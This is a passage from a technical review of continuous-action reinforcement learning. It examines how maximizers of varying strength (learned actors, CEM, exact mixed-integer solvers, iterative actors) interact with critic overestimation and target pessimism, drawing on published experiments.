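The first inequality holds because the critic's value rises fastest along the critic's gradient, and the last holds because the true value rises fastest along the true gradient. We assume the middle one, which means that the critic doesn't underestimate the value of $\pi_t$ on average. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's value for the new policy is at least as high as that policy's true value. The proof of the optimizer's curse has the same structure, except that the choice there is between alternatives and here it is between directions.

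For example, suppose an action has two dimensions and the critic is exact at the current action. The true value rises by 1 per unit of the first dimension and doesn't depend on the second, but the critic's value rises by 1 per unit of either. A step of length 0.01 along the critic's gradient moves equally in both dimensions. It raises the critic's value by 0.0141 and the true value by 0.0071, so the critic now overestimates by about 0.007. A step of the same length along the true value's gradient would have raised both values by 0.01. If the slopes stay the same for 100 steps along the critic's gradient, the overestimation grows to 0.71.

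The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It also requires steps of equal length. For ordinary gradient steps, Fujimoto's group need the stronger assumption that the critic is right on average along the path of the ideal update. If the critic's estimates start out too low, they can still be too low after the update. The group worry that the bias may build up over many updates, though they don't claim that one step does much harm. They also worry that the actor moves toward overrated actions and then reinforces them in the next update.

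Their measurements of DDPG on a simulated hopper and a two-legged walker showed clear overestimation on both tasks. In a similar check in 2015, Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG's estimates were accurate on simple tasks, without a systematic bias, and less accurate on harder ones. Using a learned actor therefore doesn't always lead to overestimation, but it can, even though the actor only maximizes locally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) still lists overestimation as one of DDPG's weaknesses.

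Another of Fujimoto's experiments tracked the critic's value for a state of the hopper task, using either a fixed policy or one that learned, with target networks that changed at different speeds. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged to similar values at every speed, although they fluctuated more when the targets changed quickly. With an actor that kept maximizing the critic, quickly changing targets made the values diverge. The small errors in the targets became a serious problem only when an actor was also maximizing over them.

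They also removed TD3's three additions one at a time and averaged the returns over ten runs:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
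| Without all three (tuned DDPG) | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

If the actor were weak enough to be safe, removing pessimism from the targets should make little difference. On Ant, removing it reduced the return by about 80%, even though actor updates were still delayed and the targets still had noise. On HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly. Updating the actor half as often helped on Hopper and perhaps on Ant, but not on the other two tasks. Where it helped, the slower actor may not be the reason, because the delay also slows updates to the target networks.

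The minimum tends to make values too low, as *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes. Low values in a TD3 critic therefore don't prove that its actor avoids overrated actions, since the pessimistic targets may be offsetting the overestimation those actions cause.

### Many small steps

Each actor update is tiny, but the updates accumulate, whereas a search starts from scratch in each state. In a run of a million time steps, TD3 updates its actor about 500,000 times. The critic changes only slightly between updates, so the actor can keep moving in the same direction for a long time.

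Suppose actions have six dimensions, each between −1 and 1, and the critic has the same false peak in every state, where it overestimates by 10. The peak covers a fifth of the range in each dimension, or 0.0064% of all actions. A search with 100 random candidates has a 0.6% chance of sampling it. If the critic is accurate elsewhere, the average overestimation is about 0.06. Now suppose the critic's values slope gently up to the peak from the actor's current action. An actor that moves 0.001 per update in each dimension can cross the whole range in 2,000 updates. It then chooses the overrated action in every state, and the average overestimation is 10. In this example, the actor is a much stronger maximizer than the search and does far more damage. Fujimoto's experiments didn't compare an actor with a brief random search, so how often this happens in real training is unknown.

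The actor can reach an erroneous peak in the critic only if the error lasts long enough. An agent that keeps collecting data tries actions close to the actor's output, so it gathers experience along the way to the peak, which can correct the critic before the actor arrives. A random search, by contrast, may jump straight to an action far from anything in the data. The actor's gradual movement therefore gives some protection during online learning, but much less when no new data arrive.

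Sharing weights across states also averages out some of the critic's errors. In an extreme case, an actor outputs the same action in every state and trains on batches of 100 states. If the error in the critic's slope is independent in each state, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the batch average has standard deviation $\sigma/10$. A search would respond to the full error in every state. But if the critic wrongly predicts in all states that more torque is better, averaging doesn't remove the error, and it pushes the actor toward more torque in every update. A flexible actor can also learn errors specific to one state, if they last long enough.

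Amos also warns that ordinary actors can over-optimize the critic's estimates early in training, but expects the problem to be worse for actors that refine their answers iteratively. Whether an actor or a search finds more error depends partly on the shape of the critic. A search with enough candidates will find a false peak surrounded by low values, which an actor tends to miss. But an actor can follow a long slope to a false peak that a small random search would almost never sample. Two maximizers with the same average shortfall on a frozen critic can therefore expose the agent to quite different errors.

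## What happens when search and amortization are combined?

A search such as CEM starts from scratch in every state, whereas an actor reuses what it learned from earlier states but outputs an action without evaluating it with the critic. Several methods combine the two by training a network on the best actions that a search finds. In most of them, the network then supplies candidates for the next search.

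### Amortized Q-learning

Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020), in *Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization*, train a proposal network $\mu$ alongside the critic. Their method, Amortized Q-learning (AQL), does the following in each state:

1. Draw $M$ candidates uniformly from all allowed actions and $N$ from the proposal network.
2. Score all of them with the critic, and call the best one $a^*$.
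3. Use $a^*$ to control the agent, apart from occasional random actions, and to compute the training target.
4. Train the proposal network to make $a^*$ more likely.

The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal L(\mu;s)=-\log\mu(a^*|s)-\lambda\,\mathcal H(\mu(\cdot|s)).$$

The first term falls as the probability of $a^*$ rises. The second rewards entropy, which stops the proposal from collapsing onto a single action and getting stuck there. Training never uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so the method also works with discrete actions.

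The uniform candidates can find a peak that the proposal has missed, and the proposal resamples good actions found earlier. The proposal doesn't have to be precise, because even if it gives the near-best actions a total probability of only 3%, 100 draws include at least one of them 95% of the time.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2022) shows that training a distribution towards the best action can lower the average value of the actions it draws. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and a softmax distribution gives them probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. A gradient step of size 0.1 towards the best action changes these to about 1.2%, 89.1% and 9.7%. The average value falls from 0.82 to 0.814 because most of the probability taken from the second action goes to the third. The drop matters less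 for AQL than for an agent that acts on a random draw, because AQL uses only the candidate with the highest critic value.

### Tests with up to 21 action dimensions

Van de Wiele and colleagues tested AQL on 39 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. The main version allowed five levels in each action dimension and used 100 proposal candidates and 400 uniform ones. The team compared it with four other methods:

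- Uniform search, which replaced the learned proposal with a fixed uniform one on the same grid.
- CEM, with 100 candidates in each of three rounds and ten elites.
- D3PG, a distributed version of DDPG.
- IMPALA, an actor-critic method that doesn't maximize a Q-function.

AQL had the highest average return over all tasks, and IMPALA did worse than the other methods on most of them. The methods differed less on tasks with one or two action dimensions. With four to six dimensions, D3PG did worse on average than the methods that search. On the high-dimensional tasks, AQL and D3PG clearly beat uniform search and CEM. Uniform search and CEM largely failed to learn the 21-dimensional humanoid tasks, while AQL's policies were competitive with D3PG's.

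The comparison with uniform search is the cleaner test of the learned proposal because both methods used the same grid. It suggests that a stronger maximizer improves returns when actions have many dimensions. But each agent used its own maximizer both to compute targets and to collect data, so the gain could come from either. The experiments measured returns but did not measure overestimation.

The comparison with CEM is harder to interpret because CEM scored 300 candidates per decision instead of 500 and searched continuous actions instead of a grid. A continuous version of AQL, with Gaussian proposals, also failed on the high-dimensional tasks, so the grid may explain part of AQL's lead over CEM. The Gaussians had a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, so in 21 dimensions a typical draw lies about 2.3 from the centre of the proposal, although each dimension's range is only 2 wide. Even a proposal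 centred on the best action would rarely produce an action close to it.

The fixed spread can't be the whole explanation, because continuous AQL was competitive with the best grid version in earlier runs with a different network and optimizer. D3PG was the second-worst method in those runs and the second-best in the main ones, so the rankings depend heavily on tuning.

### Why CEM may fall behind in many dimensions

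CEM selects whole actions, so an elite action can have many poor components. Suppose the critic's value is the sum of the torques, each between −1 and 1, so the best action is 1 in every dimension. The ten best of 100 uniform candidates have an average torque of about 0.9 in one dimension but only about 0.2 in 21 dimensions, because candidates with high totals still contain many low torques. The 21-dimensional average rises to about 0.4 in the second round and 0.6 in the third, when the search ends.

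In this example, each round's progress per dimension, measured in standard deviations, shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. The Gaussian also narrows each round, so later steps are smaller. A learned proposal can make the same kind of progress over thousands of training updates instead of three rounds.

CEM also has difficulty with joints that must move together. A Gaussian that represents every relationship between 21 dimensions needs 231 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from ten elites, so the CEM in this comparison fitted each dimension separately. AQL's proposal sampled the dimensions in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones, but a version that sampled them independently did only slightly worse on average. Slow progress in many dimensions may therefore have hurt CEM more than ignoring the relationships between them did.

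More rounds or candidates would help CEM, though each decision would take more computation. Van de Wiele and colleagues suggest starting CEM from the learned proposal, but they didn't test this.

### Approximate against exact maximization

AQL also did better than an exact maximizer in one experiment. In DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, the agent chose among 3,528 combinations of turning, moving and other controls, few enough to score every one. Van de Wiele and colleagues compared an agent that did so with AQL, which scored 100 actions sampled from its proposal distribution and 500 sampled uniformly. Both agents used the same network architecture and optimizer.

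AQL reached a higher final score than exact maximization on both maze-exploration tasks, with five runs each, and exact maximization took about ten times as long. The 500 uniform candidates alone would include the critic's highest-valued action only 13% of the time, so AQL's maximization depended partly on how good the learned proposal was.

Of all the AQL experiments, this one comes closest to varying only the maximizer's strength, and the weaker maximizer did better. The team offers two possible reasons but tested neither. Imperfect maximization adds randomness to the agent's behaviour, which may improve exploration, and it may also reduce overestimation. Using exact maximization only in the targets, or only for choosing actions, would help to separate the two explanations.

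### Learning from the top fraction

AQL trains its proposal on a single winner per state. Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Expert*, instead draw all the candidates from the actor, keep a top fraction such as the best fifth, and raise the probability of every action kept:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\sum_{a\in\text{top fifth}}\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a|s)$$

This method carries out CEM's refitting step gradually over training. A network outputs the distribution, so each refit also changes the candidates it will produce in similar states. The critic, called the expert, learns by Q-learning. Its target uses the actor's most likely action, optionally improved by a few steps of gradient ascent.

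Without uniformly sampled candidates, the method can find a distant peak only if the actor assigns it some probability. Lim and colleagues therefore use a mixture of two Gaussians and keep each variance above about 0.37. In a test with one state and two reward peaks, of heights 1 and 1.5, their agent reliably learned the best action, while earlier methods that restrict the critic's shape did poorly.

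On four standard tasks, their agent performed as well as or better than its competitors. They also report that the learned search did at least as well as running CEM at every step, with less computation. This supports the idea that reusing earlier searches can replace much of the work of a new one. But comparing performance doesn't establish which method comes closer to a frozen critic's maximum, or how much either overestimates.

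They also proved that the actor's updates come to follow the average CEM update over states, assuming that the number of candidates keeps growing and the actor learns faster than the critic. In TD3, by contrast, the actor learns more slowly than the critic because its updates are delayed. The proof requires the critic's values to be bounded but not accurate, so an actor that follows CEM closely would also follow it to a false peak in those values.

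*Greedy Actor-Critic*, a later version by Neumann, Lim and colleagues, draws the candidates from a separate proposal policy that narrows more slowly than the actor. The actor can then concentrate on the best actions while the search stays broad. GRAC (Shao and colleagues, 2020) trains an actor on the critic's gradient and uses CEM to search a wider area around the actor's action for higher critic values.

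### A network that replaces the search

At deployment, even a short search can be too slow for a robot. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies*, therefore use CEM only during training. CEM chooses the agent's actions and the actions in the targets, which take the lower of two critic values, as in TD3. Meanwhile a network learns to imitate CEM by minimizing

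$$\lVert\pi_\phi(s)-a_{\text{CEM}}(s)\rVert^2.$$

After training, the network acts alone. The table gives average computing times per episode on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task.

| Method | Seconds per training episode | Seconds per episode after training |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5.67 | 2.35 |
| SAC | 11.00 | 2.35 |
| CEM, two rounds | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| CEM, four rounds | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Guided network, two rounds | 11.03 | 2.35 |
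| Guided network, four rounds | 14.46 | 2.35 |

The network runs episodes 2.7 times as fast as two-round CEM and 4.3 times as fast as four-round CEM. Training takes longer because the program has to both run CEM and train the network.

The guided network had the best or second-best return on all five simulated tasks, with four runs per task. TD3 clearly won on Ant, but the guided network did much better than TD3 on Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions. So CEM can produce useful training data and targets even in a large action space, and its failure on AQL's humanoid tasks probably wasn't due to the number of action dimensions alone. The 2019 agent also had pessimistic targets, which AQL and its baselines lacked. The researchers tuned all methods on HalfCheetah and used the same settings on the other tasks. They note that SAC can do much better on Humanoid with settings chosen for that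 task.

Across many settings on HalfCheetah, the network did slightly better than the CEM policy it imitated. The network didn't influence the critic's training or data collection, so this result nearly isolates the effect of using a different maximizer at deployment with the same kind of critic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had expected imitation to average out the randomness in CEM's choices. They didn't report whether the network or CEM chose actions with higher critic values, so it's unclear whether the network was a stronger maximizer or a weaker one that avoided some errors.

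Averaging CEM's actions can also do harm. If CEM reaches for the left object half the time and the right one otherwise, the squared error is smallest when the network reaches between them. A loss that compares values instead of actions avoids this. Ryu and colleagues train their optional action network so that the critic's value for its action matches the highest value their optimizer found. If both grasps have that value, either one minimizes the loss.

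Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained networks on the critic's gradient, like a DDPG actor, while CEM still chose the data and the targets. These networks were more sensitive to the settings, especially when their training began only after the critic had stopped changing. Networks trained to imitate CEM did well whether they were trained alongside the critic or afterward. The researchers suspect that gradient training on a fixed critic gets stuck at local maxima. It may also have found more actions that the critic rates too highly, and we can't tell from returns alone which explanation is right.

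A related approach in *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* uses greedier updates for the critic and keeps slow gradient updates for the acting policy.

### QMLE

In *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024) argue that actor-critic methods handle large action spaces better than Q-learning because of three techniques that Q-learning can also use. These are sampling actions instead of enumerating them, storing good actions in a learned predictor, and using a critic that takes the action as an input and so generalizes between similar actions. They combine the three in QMLE (Q-learning with maximum likelihood estimation).

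QMLE draws candidate actions from uniform sampling, two learned predictors, and the replay buffer. One predictor outputs a single continuous action, and the other outputs a distribution over three levels in each dimension. The buffer stores the best next action found so far for each transition. When QMLE trains on that transition again, it compares the stored action with the new candidates and stores the best one.

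In the main experiments, QMLE used 1,000 candidates to choose an action and 100 to compute a target, and drew 90% of them uniformly. Searching more thoroughly for targets would take a lot of compute, since a batch of 256 transitions already needs 25,600 critic evaluations. Tavakoli and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of target candidates could also reduce overestimation, but they don't test this.

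A simple test isolated the effect of sampling candidate actions from different places. The task had one state, a two-dimensional action and two reward peaks, so there were no later values to estimate. When QMLE sampled only very close to its current prediction, it settled on the lower peak, as the deterministic actor update did. When it also sampled candidates uniformly, it reached the higher peak under all three exploration strategies tested. The learned critic was accurate enough in this task for a higher critic value to mean a better action.

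On control tasks with up to 38 action dimensions, QMLE matched or beat DDPG on 14 of the 16 that had published DDPG results, using between a tenth and a hundredth as many training steps. It did worse than DMPO, a stronger actor-critic method, on tasks with many action dimensions. These results support the claim that Q-learning can handle large action spaces without an actor trained on the critic's gradient. They don't show how much the maximizer contributed, because the DDPG scores came from earlier work and the two agents differed in other ways, such as their networks and replay methods.

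### Two candidates or 1,000

Tavakoli and colleagues tested QMLE with two candidates and with 1,000. In the main text, they describe the effect on final performance as negligible, but in the appendix they say that more candidates improve performance. These statements can both be true if the gain is small or appears mainly during learning. Either way, using 500 times as many candidates did not make the agent clearly worse.

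This test comes closer than most to varying the strength of maximization, but the number of candidates is a poor measure of that strength. With two candidates, QMLE can still propose a learned action and compare it with the stored one. If a transition stays in the buffer for a million time steps, training uses it about 26 times on average. So at the main experiments' rate of 90 uniform candidates per target, the stored action would be the best of about 2,300 if the critic didn't change. The critic does change, but an agent with a small budget per target can still search thoroughly over time.

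Another experiment compared the full method with a version that lacked the learned predictor, giving each two candidate actions. The full version drew one candidate from the predictor and one uniformly, while the other drew both uniformly. Returns were considerably lower without the predictor, especially as the tasks approached six dimensions. Two uniform draws are a very weak search, so the result shows that a stronger maximizer can improve returns when the alternative is close to random. It doesn't show whether the predictor would still help with 1,000 candidates. Both experiments measured returns but not overestimation.

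### Remembered errors

A learned proposal can spread a rare error much faster than a search without memory. The earlier six-dimensional example had a false peak that covered 0.0064% of all actions. In any one state, 400 uniform candidates include it 2.5% of the time. Suppose the peak is in the same place in every state, and the proposal learns to generate each action as often as the search chooses it. The proposal then gives the false peak a probability of 2.5%, and 100 draws from it include the peak 92% of the time. After another round of learning, the search chooses the overrated action in nearly every state, whereas uniform search alone would still choose it in only 2.5% of states.

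A real improvement spreads in the same way. An entropy bonus slows both, since it keeps the proposal from concentrating on recent winners.

AQL and QMLE have some protection against overrated actions because the critic scores the candidates again at every decision. Once new experience lowers the critic's estimate for an overrated action below another candidate's, the agent stops choosing that action, even if the proposal still suggests it often. QMLE replaces its stored actions in the same way. A guided network that acts alone doesn't rescore candidates, so it keeps choosing the overrated action until further training changes its weights.

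## When the maximizer is made stronger during online learning, what happens?

A stronger maximizer should be less risky in online learning than with a fixed dataset, because new data can correct some of the errors it finds. Two studies come closest to testing this. Ryu and colleagues (2019) replaced approximate search with an exact solver. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) let an actor refine its answer several times before acting.

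### A critic as a mixed-integer program

CAQL (continuous action Q-learning), the method from Ryu's group, treats the maximizer as an interchangeable part. Its exact version works for critics made of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $p=w^\top x+b$, and outputs $z=\max(0,p)$. Let $M^+>0$ and $M^-<0$ be upper and lower limits on $p$, which follow from the limits on the inputs. Four linear constraints and a switch $\zeta$, which is either 0 or 1, then describe the unit exactly:

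$$z\ge p,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\le p-M^-(1-\zeta),\qquad z\le M^+\zeta$$

With $\zeta=0$, the second and fourth constraints force $z$ to be 0, and the first allows this only if $p\le 0$. With $\zeta=1$, the first and third force $z$ to equal $p$, and the second allows this only if $p\ge 0$. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so repeating the constraints for every unit describes the whole network. The state is fixed, so the unknowns are the action, the unit outputs and the switches. The solver searches for the values that maximize the critic's output.

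Take a network with two units and one action between −1 and 1:

$$z_1=\max(0,-a-0.2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,a-0.5),\qquad Q(a)=z_1+2z_2$$

The first unit has $M^+=0.8$ and $M^-=-1.2$, and the second has $M^+=0.5$ and $M^-=-1.5$. Each combination of switches limits the action to one interval, on which the critic is a straight line.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible actions | Critic's value | Highest value |
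|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.2 to 0.5 | $0$ | 0 |
| on | off | −1 to −0.2 | $-a-0.2$ | 0.8 at $a=-1$ |
| off | on | 0.5 to 1 | $2(a-0.5)$ | 1 at $a=1$ |
| on | on | none | | |

The maximum is 1, at $a=1$. Gradient ascent reaches it only from starts above 0.5, which make up a quarter of the range. From starts below −0.2 it climbs to the lower peak, and from starts between −0.2 and 0.5 it doesn't move, because the slope is zero.

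CAQL's critics had 48 hidden units, which allow up to $2^{48}$ combinations of switch settings, or about 280 trillion. A solver avoids trying most of them. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into a linear program and gives an upper bound on the critic's value. In the small example, the bound is $0.9+0.1a$, which is at most 1. The action $a=1$ reaches that value, so the solver can stop at once. Larger networks have looser bounds, so the solver then fixes some switches, recalculates the bound, and discards any branch whose bound is below the value of the best action found so far.

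The exact solver is still slow. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its median time was 84 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for CEM and 0.09 for gradient ascent. It was slowest early in training.

Later papers use the encoding where an action must satisfy strict constraints. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2023) uses it to enforce linear constraints exactly, and notes that the solutions are optimal only for the trained Q-network. *Reinforcement learning with combinatorial actions for coupled restless bandits* (2025) uses it to select from combinations of actions.

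### Exact against approximate search

Ryu and colleagues trained CAQL agents with three maximizers: the exact solver, gradient ascent and CEM. The two approximate methods ran for at most 20 iterations per maximization. The training targets used Double DQN rather than the minimum of two separately trained critics, so they had little pessimism to limit the errors a stronger maximizer might find.

The tests covered 14 combinations of task and action range. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for six of them. The results for each method are from the best of 32 settings, with ten runs per setting.

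| Task and action range | Action dimensions | Exact solver | Gradient ascent | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum [−1, 1] | 1 | −236 ± 123 | −237 ± 136 | −236 ± 116 |
| Hopper [−1, 1] | 3 | 459.8 ± 144.9 | 427.5 ± 151.2 | 417.2 ± 145.4 |
| HalfCheetah [−0.25, 0.25] | 6 | 394.8 ± 43.8 | 337.4 ± 60.0 | 339.1 ± 137.9 |
| HalfCheetah [−0.5, 0.5] | 6 | 718.6 ± 199.9 | 736.4 ± 122.8 | 686.7 ± 224.1 |
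| Ant [−0.25, 0.25] | 8 | 413.1 ± 60.0 | 443.1 ± 65.6 | 451.4 ± 54.8 |
| Humanoid [−0.25, 0.25] | 17 | 460.2 ± 143.2 | 622.8 ± 158.1 | 529.8 ± 179.9 |

The exact solver had the highest average of the three maximizers in all six combinations with one or three action dimensions, but in only one of the eight with six or more.

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, the exact solver beats gradient ascent by 32 points, about half the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance). On Humanoid, it trails by 163 points, or 2.4 standard errors. Taken alone, these two rows are stronger evidence that exact search can hurt than that it can help.

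The averages over all 32 settings strengthen the case for exact search on Hopper, where it scored 352, against 252 for gradient ascent and 242 for CEM. Poor settings seem to have lowered its scores less. The averages make the Humanoid result less clear, because the ranking changed with the action range. Exact search again trailed gradient ascent with the wider range, 267 to 364, but led with a range of [−0.1, 0.1], 327 to 235.

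Ryu and colleagues speculate that the critic, with layers of 32 and 16 units, was too small to model the harder tasks accurately, and that maximizing an inaccurate critic exactly held back learning. They didn't measure the critic's errors or its overestimation. All three maximizers used critics of the same size, so this explanation holds only if the errors harm exact search more than approximate search. That would happen if the worst errors were narrow peaks that gradient ascent and CEM usually miss. AQL's lead over exact maximization in the maze tasks may have a similar cause, but nobody tested that either.

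Another possible explanation involves CAQL's action network. CAQL computed the targets by search, but the agent's actions during data collection and evaluation came from this network, which was trained on the search's results. In 17 dimensions, the network may have matched the exact maximum less closely than it matched the results of gradient ascent. The targets would then have been based on better actions than the agent could choose. The reported returns measure the action network's behaviour, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the first.

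To keep the solver's computation manageable, Ryu's group also cut episodes from 1,000 steps to 200. They ran full-length episodes with much larger critics, up to layers of 400 and 300 units, but only with gradient ascent. That version matched or beat the best competing algorithm in all but one setting. There still appears to be no comparison of exact and approximate search on critics of that size.

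CAQL provides some evidence about inflated targets. One of its shortcuts replaces the search for the critic's maximum with an upper bound, which is fast to compute but usually too high. Using this bound for every target gave lower returns than gradient ascent on all six tasks, with 407 instead of 849 on HalfCheetah and 333 instead of 703 on Humanoid. The bound raises the target without finding a better action, so inflated targets can do serious harm even when new data keep arriving. However, the exact maximum lies below the bound and may inflate the targets far less.

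### Stopping the search early

If errors in the critic make exact search wasteful or harmful, the agent could search less while the critic is inaccurate. Ryu and colleagues tried this by changing when gradient ascent stops. It normally stops when a step changes the critic's value by less than a fixed tolerance, or after 200 steps in this experiment. The adaptive version instead sets the tolerance after $t$ training steps to

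$$\tau_t=k_1k_2^{\,t}\times\text{average of }\left|y-Q_\theta(s,a)\right|,$$

where $y$ is a target computed with the action network, $k_1$ sets the initial scale and $k_2<1$ makes the tolerance shrink over time. A critic that disagrees strongly with its targets therefore gets a crude search, and a more accurate one gets a thorough search. The table compares one version of this rule ($k_1=1$) with fixed searches of one and 200 steps.

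| Task | One step | 200 steps | Adaptive | Average steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −158 | −145 | −144 | 58 |
| Hopper | 360 | 371 | 460 | 60 |
| Walker2D | 282 | 274 | 309 | 60 |
| HalfCheetah | 729 | 838 | 864 | 114 |
| Ant | 421 | 373 | 388 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 690 | 690 | 116 |

Increasing the search from one step to 200 helped most on Humanoid, the task with the most action dimensions, where it raised the return by about two standard errors. On Ant, the one-step agent had a higher score, but its return dropped sharply after the peak and training never stabilized. On Hopper and Walker2D, the number of steps made little difference. So a moderately strong search can help even with these small critics.

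The adaptive rule did about as well as 200 steps, or better, on every task while using far fewer steps. Its largest gain, on Hopper, is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the evidence that it saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves the policy.

Ryu's group also gave the exact solver an adaptive tolerance, which let it stop before proving its answer optimal. This raised average returns in four of five settings, but lowered them from 460 to 410 on Humanoid with the wider range, where exact search had done worst relative to gradient ascent. If too much precision had caused that poor result, a looser solver should have helped there, but the drop is small compared with the spread, so it doesn't rule out that explanation.

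### An actor that refines its answer

Marino and colleagues made a learned actor stronger instead of replacing it. They started from SAC, whose actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian in one pass, and called this a direct actor. Their iterative actor starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then updates them several times, usually five, before the agent acts.

Let $\lambda$ stand for the current means and standard deviations, and let $\mathcal J$ be SAC's objective, the expected critic value plus the entropy bonus. Each refinement has the form

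$$\lambda\leftarrow f_\phi\left(s,\lambda,\nabla_\lambda\mathcal J\right),$$

so the network $f_\phi$ receives the gradient of the objective at its own latest answer. It outputs a proposal $\delta$ and a gate $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which combine as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\omega\odot\lambda+(1-\omega)\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching components. If the current mean torque is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and the gate is 0.75, the new mean is $0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.8=0.35$.

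Ordinary gradient ascent uses a preset rule to decide how far to move. The iterative actor learns this from earlier states, which makes it much faster. When Marino and colleagues gave Adam, CEM and the iterative actor the same critics and starting points, Adam and CEM needed more than ten times as many iterations to reach comparable values of the objective.

The researchers estimated the amortization gap by improving each actor's answer in 100 states with 100 steps of Adam and measuring the rise in $\mathcal J$. On every task, iterative actors had gaps similar to or smaller than those of direct actors, and five additional refinements after training reduced the gaps further. Adam searches only uphill from the actor's answer, so the estimate would miss a higher peak elsewhere. Each actor had also trained with its own critic, so the gaps were measured on different functions.

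For both kinds of actor, the gaps were small relative to the objective. SAC's direct actor was already close to a local maximum of its critic on these tasks, so a stronger local maximizer could gain little in any one state.

### More pessimism for a stronger maximizer

The improved actor made the critic less accurate at first. SAC's targets use the lower of two critic values, and Marino and colleagues rewrote this minimum in a form that allows more or less pessimism:

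$$\hat Q=\mu_Q-\beta\,\sigma_Q$$

Here $\mu_Q$ is the mean of the two values and $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the minimum of the two. If the critics give 10 and 8, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the target uses 8 with $\beta=1$ and 6.5 with $\beta=2.5$, which is lower than either critic's value. If the critics agree, $\beta$ has no effect, so a larger $\beta$ can't remove an error that both share.

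With the standard $\beta=1$, the iterative agent overestimated more than the direct one, and its policy changed faster during training. Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 reduced both problems. This is direct evidence that a stronger maximizer can increase overestimation in online learning. It is consistent with Amos's warning about better optimizers and with the calculation by Lan's group, in which a stronger maximizer requires taking the minimum over more critics to cancel the bias.

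Marino and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's estimates with real outcomes at 100 state-action pairs collected by a random policy. Their figures therefore include bias that had spread through the training targets, but not any additional error at the actions the iterative actor chose, which could be larger.

A calculation in *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) also links the required pessimism to the strength of the maximizer. It assumes that the critic's values vary with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In a SAC-style agent with temperature $\alpha$, a penalty of $\beta\sigma$ then prevents overestimation from this variation if

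$$\beta\ge\frac{\sigma}{2\alpha}$$

holds for the largest $\sigma$ in any state and action. With $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the condition is $\beta\ge2.5$. Halving the temperature concentrates the actor on higher-valued actions and doubles the required $\beta$ to 5. The condition guarantees enough pessimism, but a smaller $\beta$ may be enough in practice, and Marino and colleagues warn that too large a value makes the targets so low that training suffers.

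A weak maximizer can have the opposite problem, with values that are too low. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found this after shrinking SAC's actor. Replacing the pessimistic minimum of the two critics with their mean, or even their maximum, often improved the return considerably. On one hopping task, the small actor sometimes did better than a full-sized actor with the usual minimum. A smaller network is probably a weaker maximizer, although its size can affect learning in other ways too. An experiment that changes the maximizer but keeps the same pessimism may therefore test how well the two fit together. Retuning pessimism for each maximizer changes two things at once, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the maximizer's strength.

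### Refinements during training and after it

With the extra pessimism, the iterative agent matched or beat the direct one on all the simulated tasks Marino and colleagues tried, with five runs each. However, the tuned agents differed in more than the maximizer. The iterative agent used $\beta=1.5$ on Hopper and 2.5 elsewhere, while the direct agent kept $\beta=1$ because higher values hadn't helped it. Each agent also used whichever of two critic architectures worked better for it on each task. On HalfCheetah, the direct agent's critic had three layers of 512 units and the iterative agent's had two layers of 256. On Walker2d, the architectures were swapped.

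Comparing training with one, two and five refinements is a cleaner test because the kind of actor stays the same. On HalfCheetah, more refinements generally gave a higher return and a smaller amortization gap. Other tasks followed this trend less closely. On Walker2d, one refinement already beat the direct actor. It did slightly worse than two or five, but most of that difference disappeared later in training.

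Part of the iterative actor's benefit may come from exploration. Its gradient estimates are random, so repeated runs in the same state can end at different peaks. The agent tries several good actions instead of returning to one as a direct actor would, and its critic learns from more varied data. Marino's group tested this by giving the direct actor a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. This eliminated the difference in return on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah, where the flexible actor also had a larger amortization gap early in training. Better exploration could explain the results on Hopper and Walker2d, while more accurate maximization seems to have contributed on HalfCheetah.

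The researchers then strengthened trained actors without further training. They added 50 gradient steps to the direct actor's action in each state, and the return didn't noticeably change. They also doubled the iterative actor's refinements from five to ten. This brought it closer to its critic's maximum, but its return stayed about the same on some tasks and fell slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These tests freeze the critic and change only the maximizer, so they isolate the effect of the maximizer's strength better than any comparison of separately trained agents.

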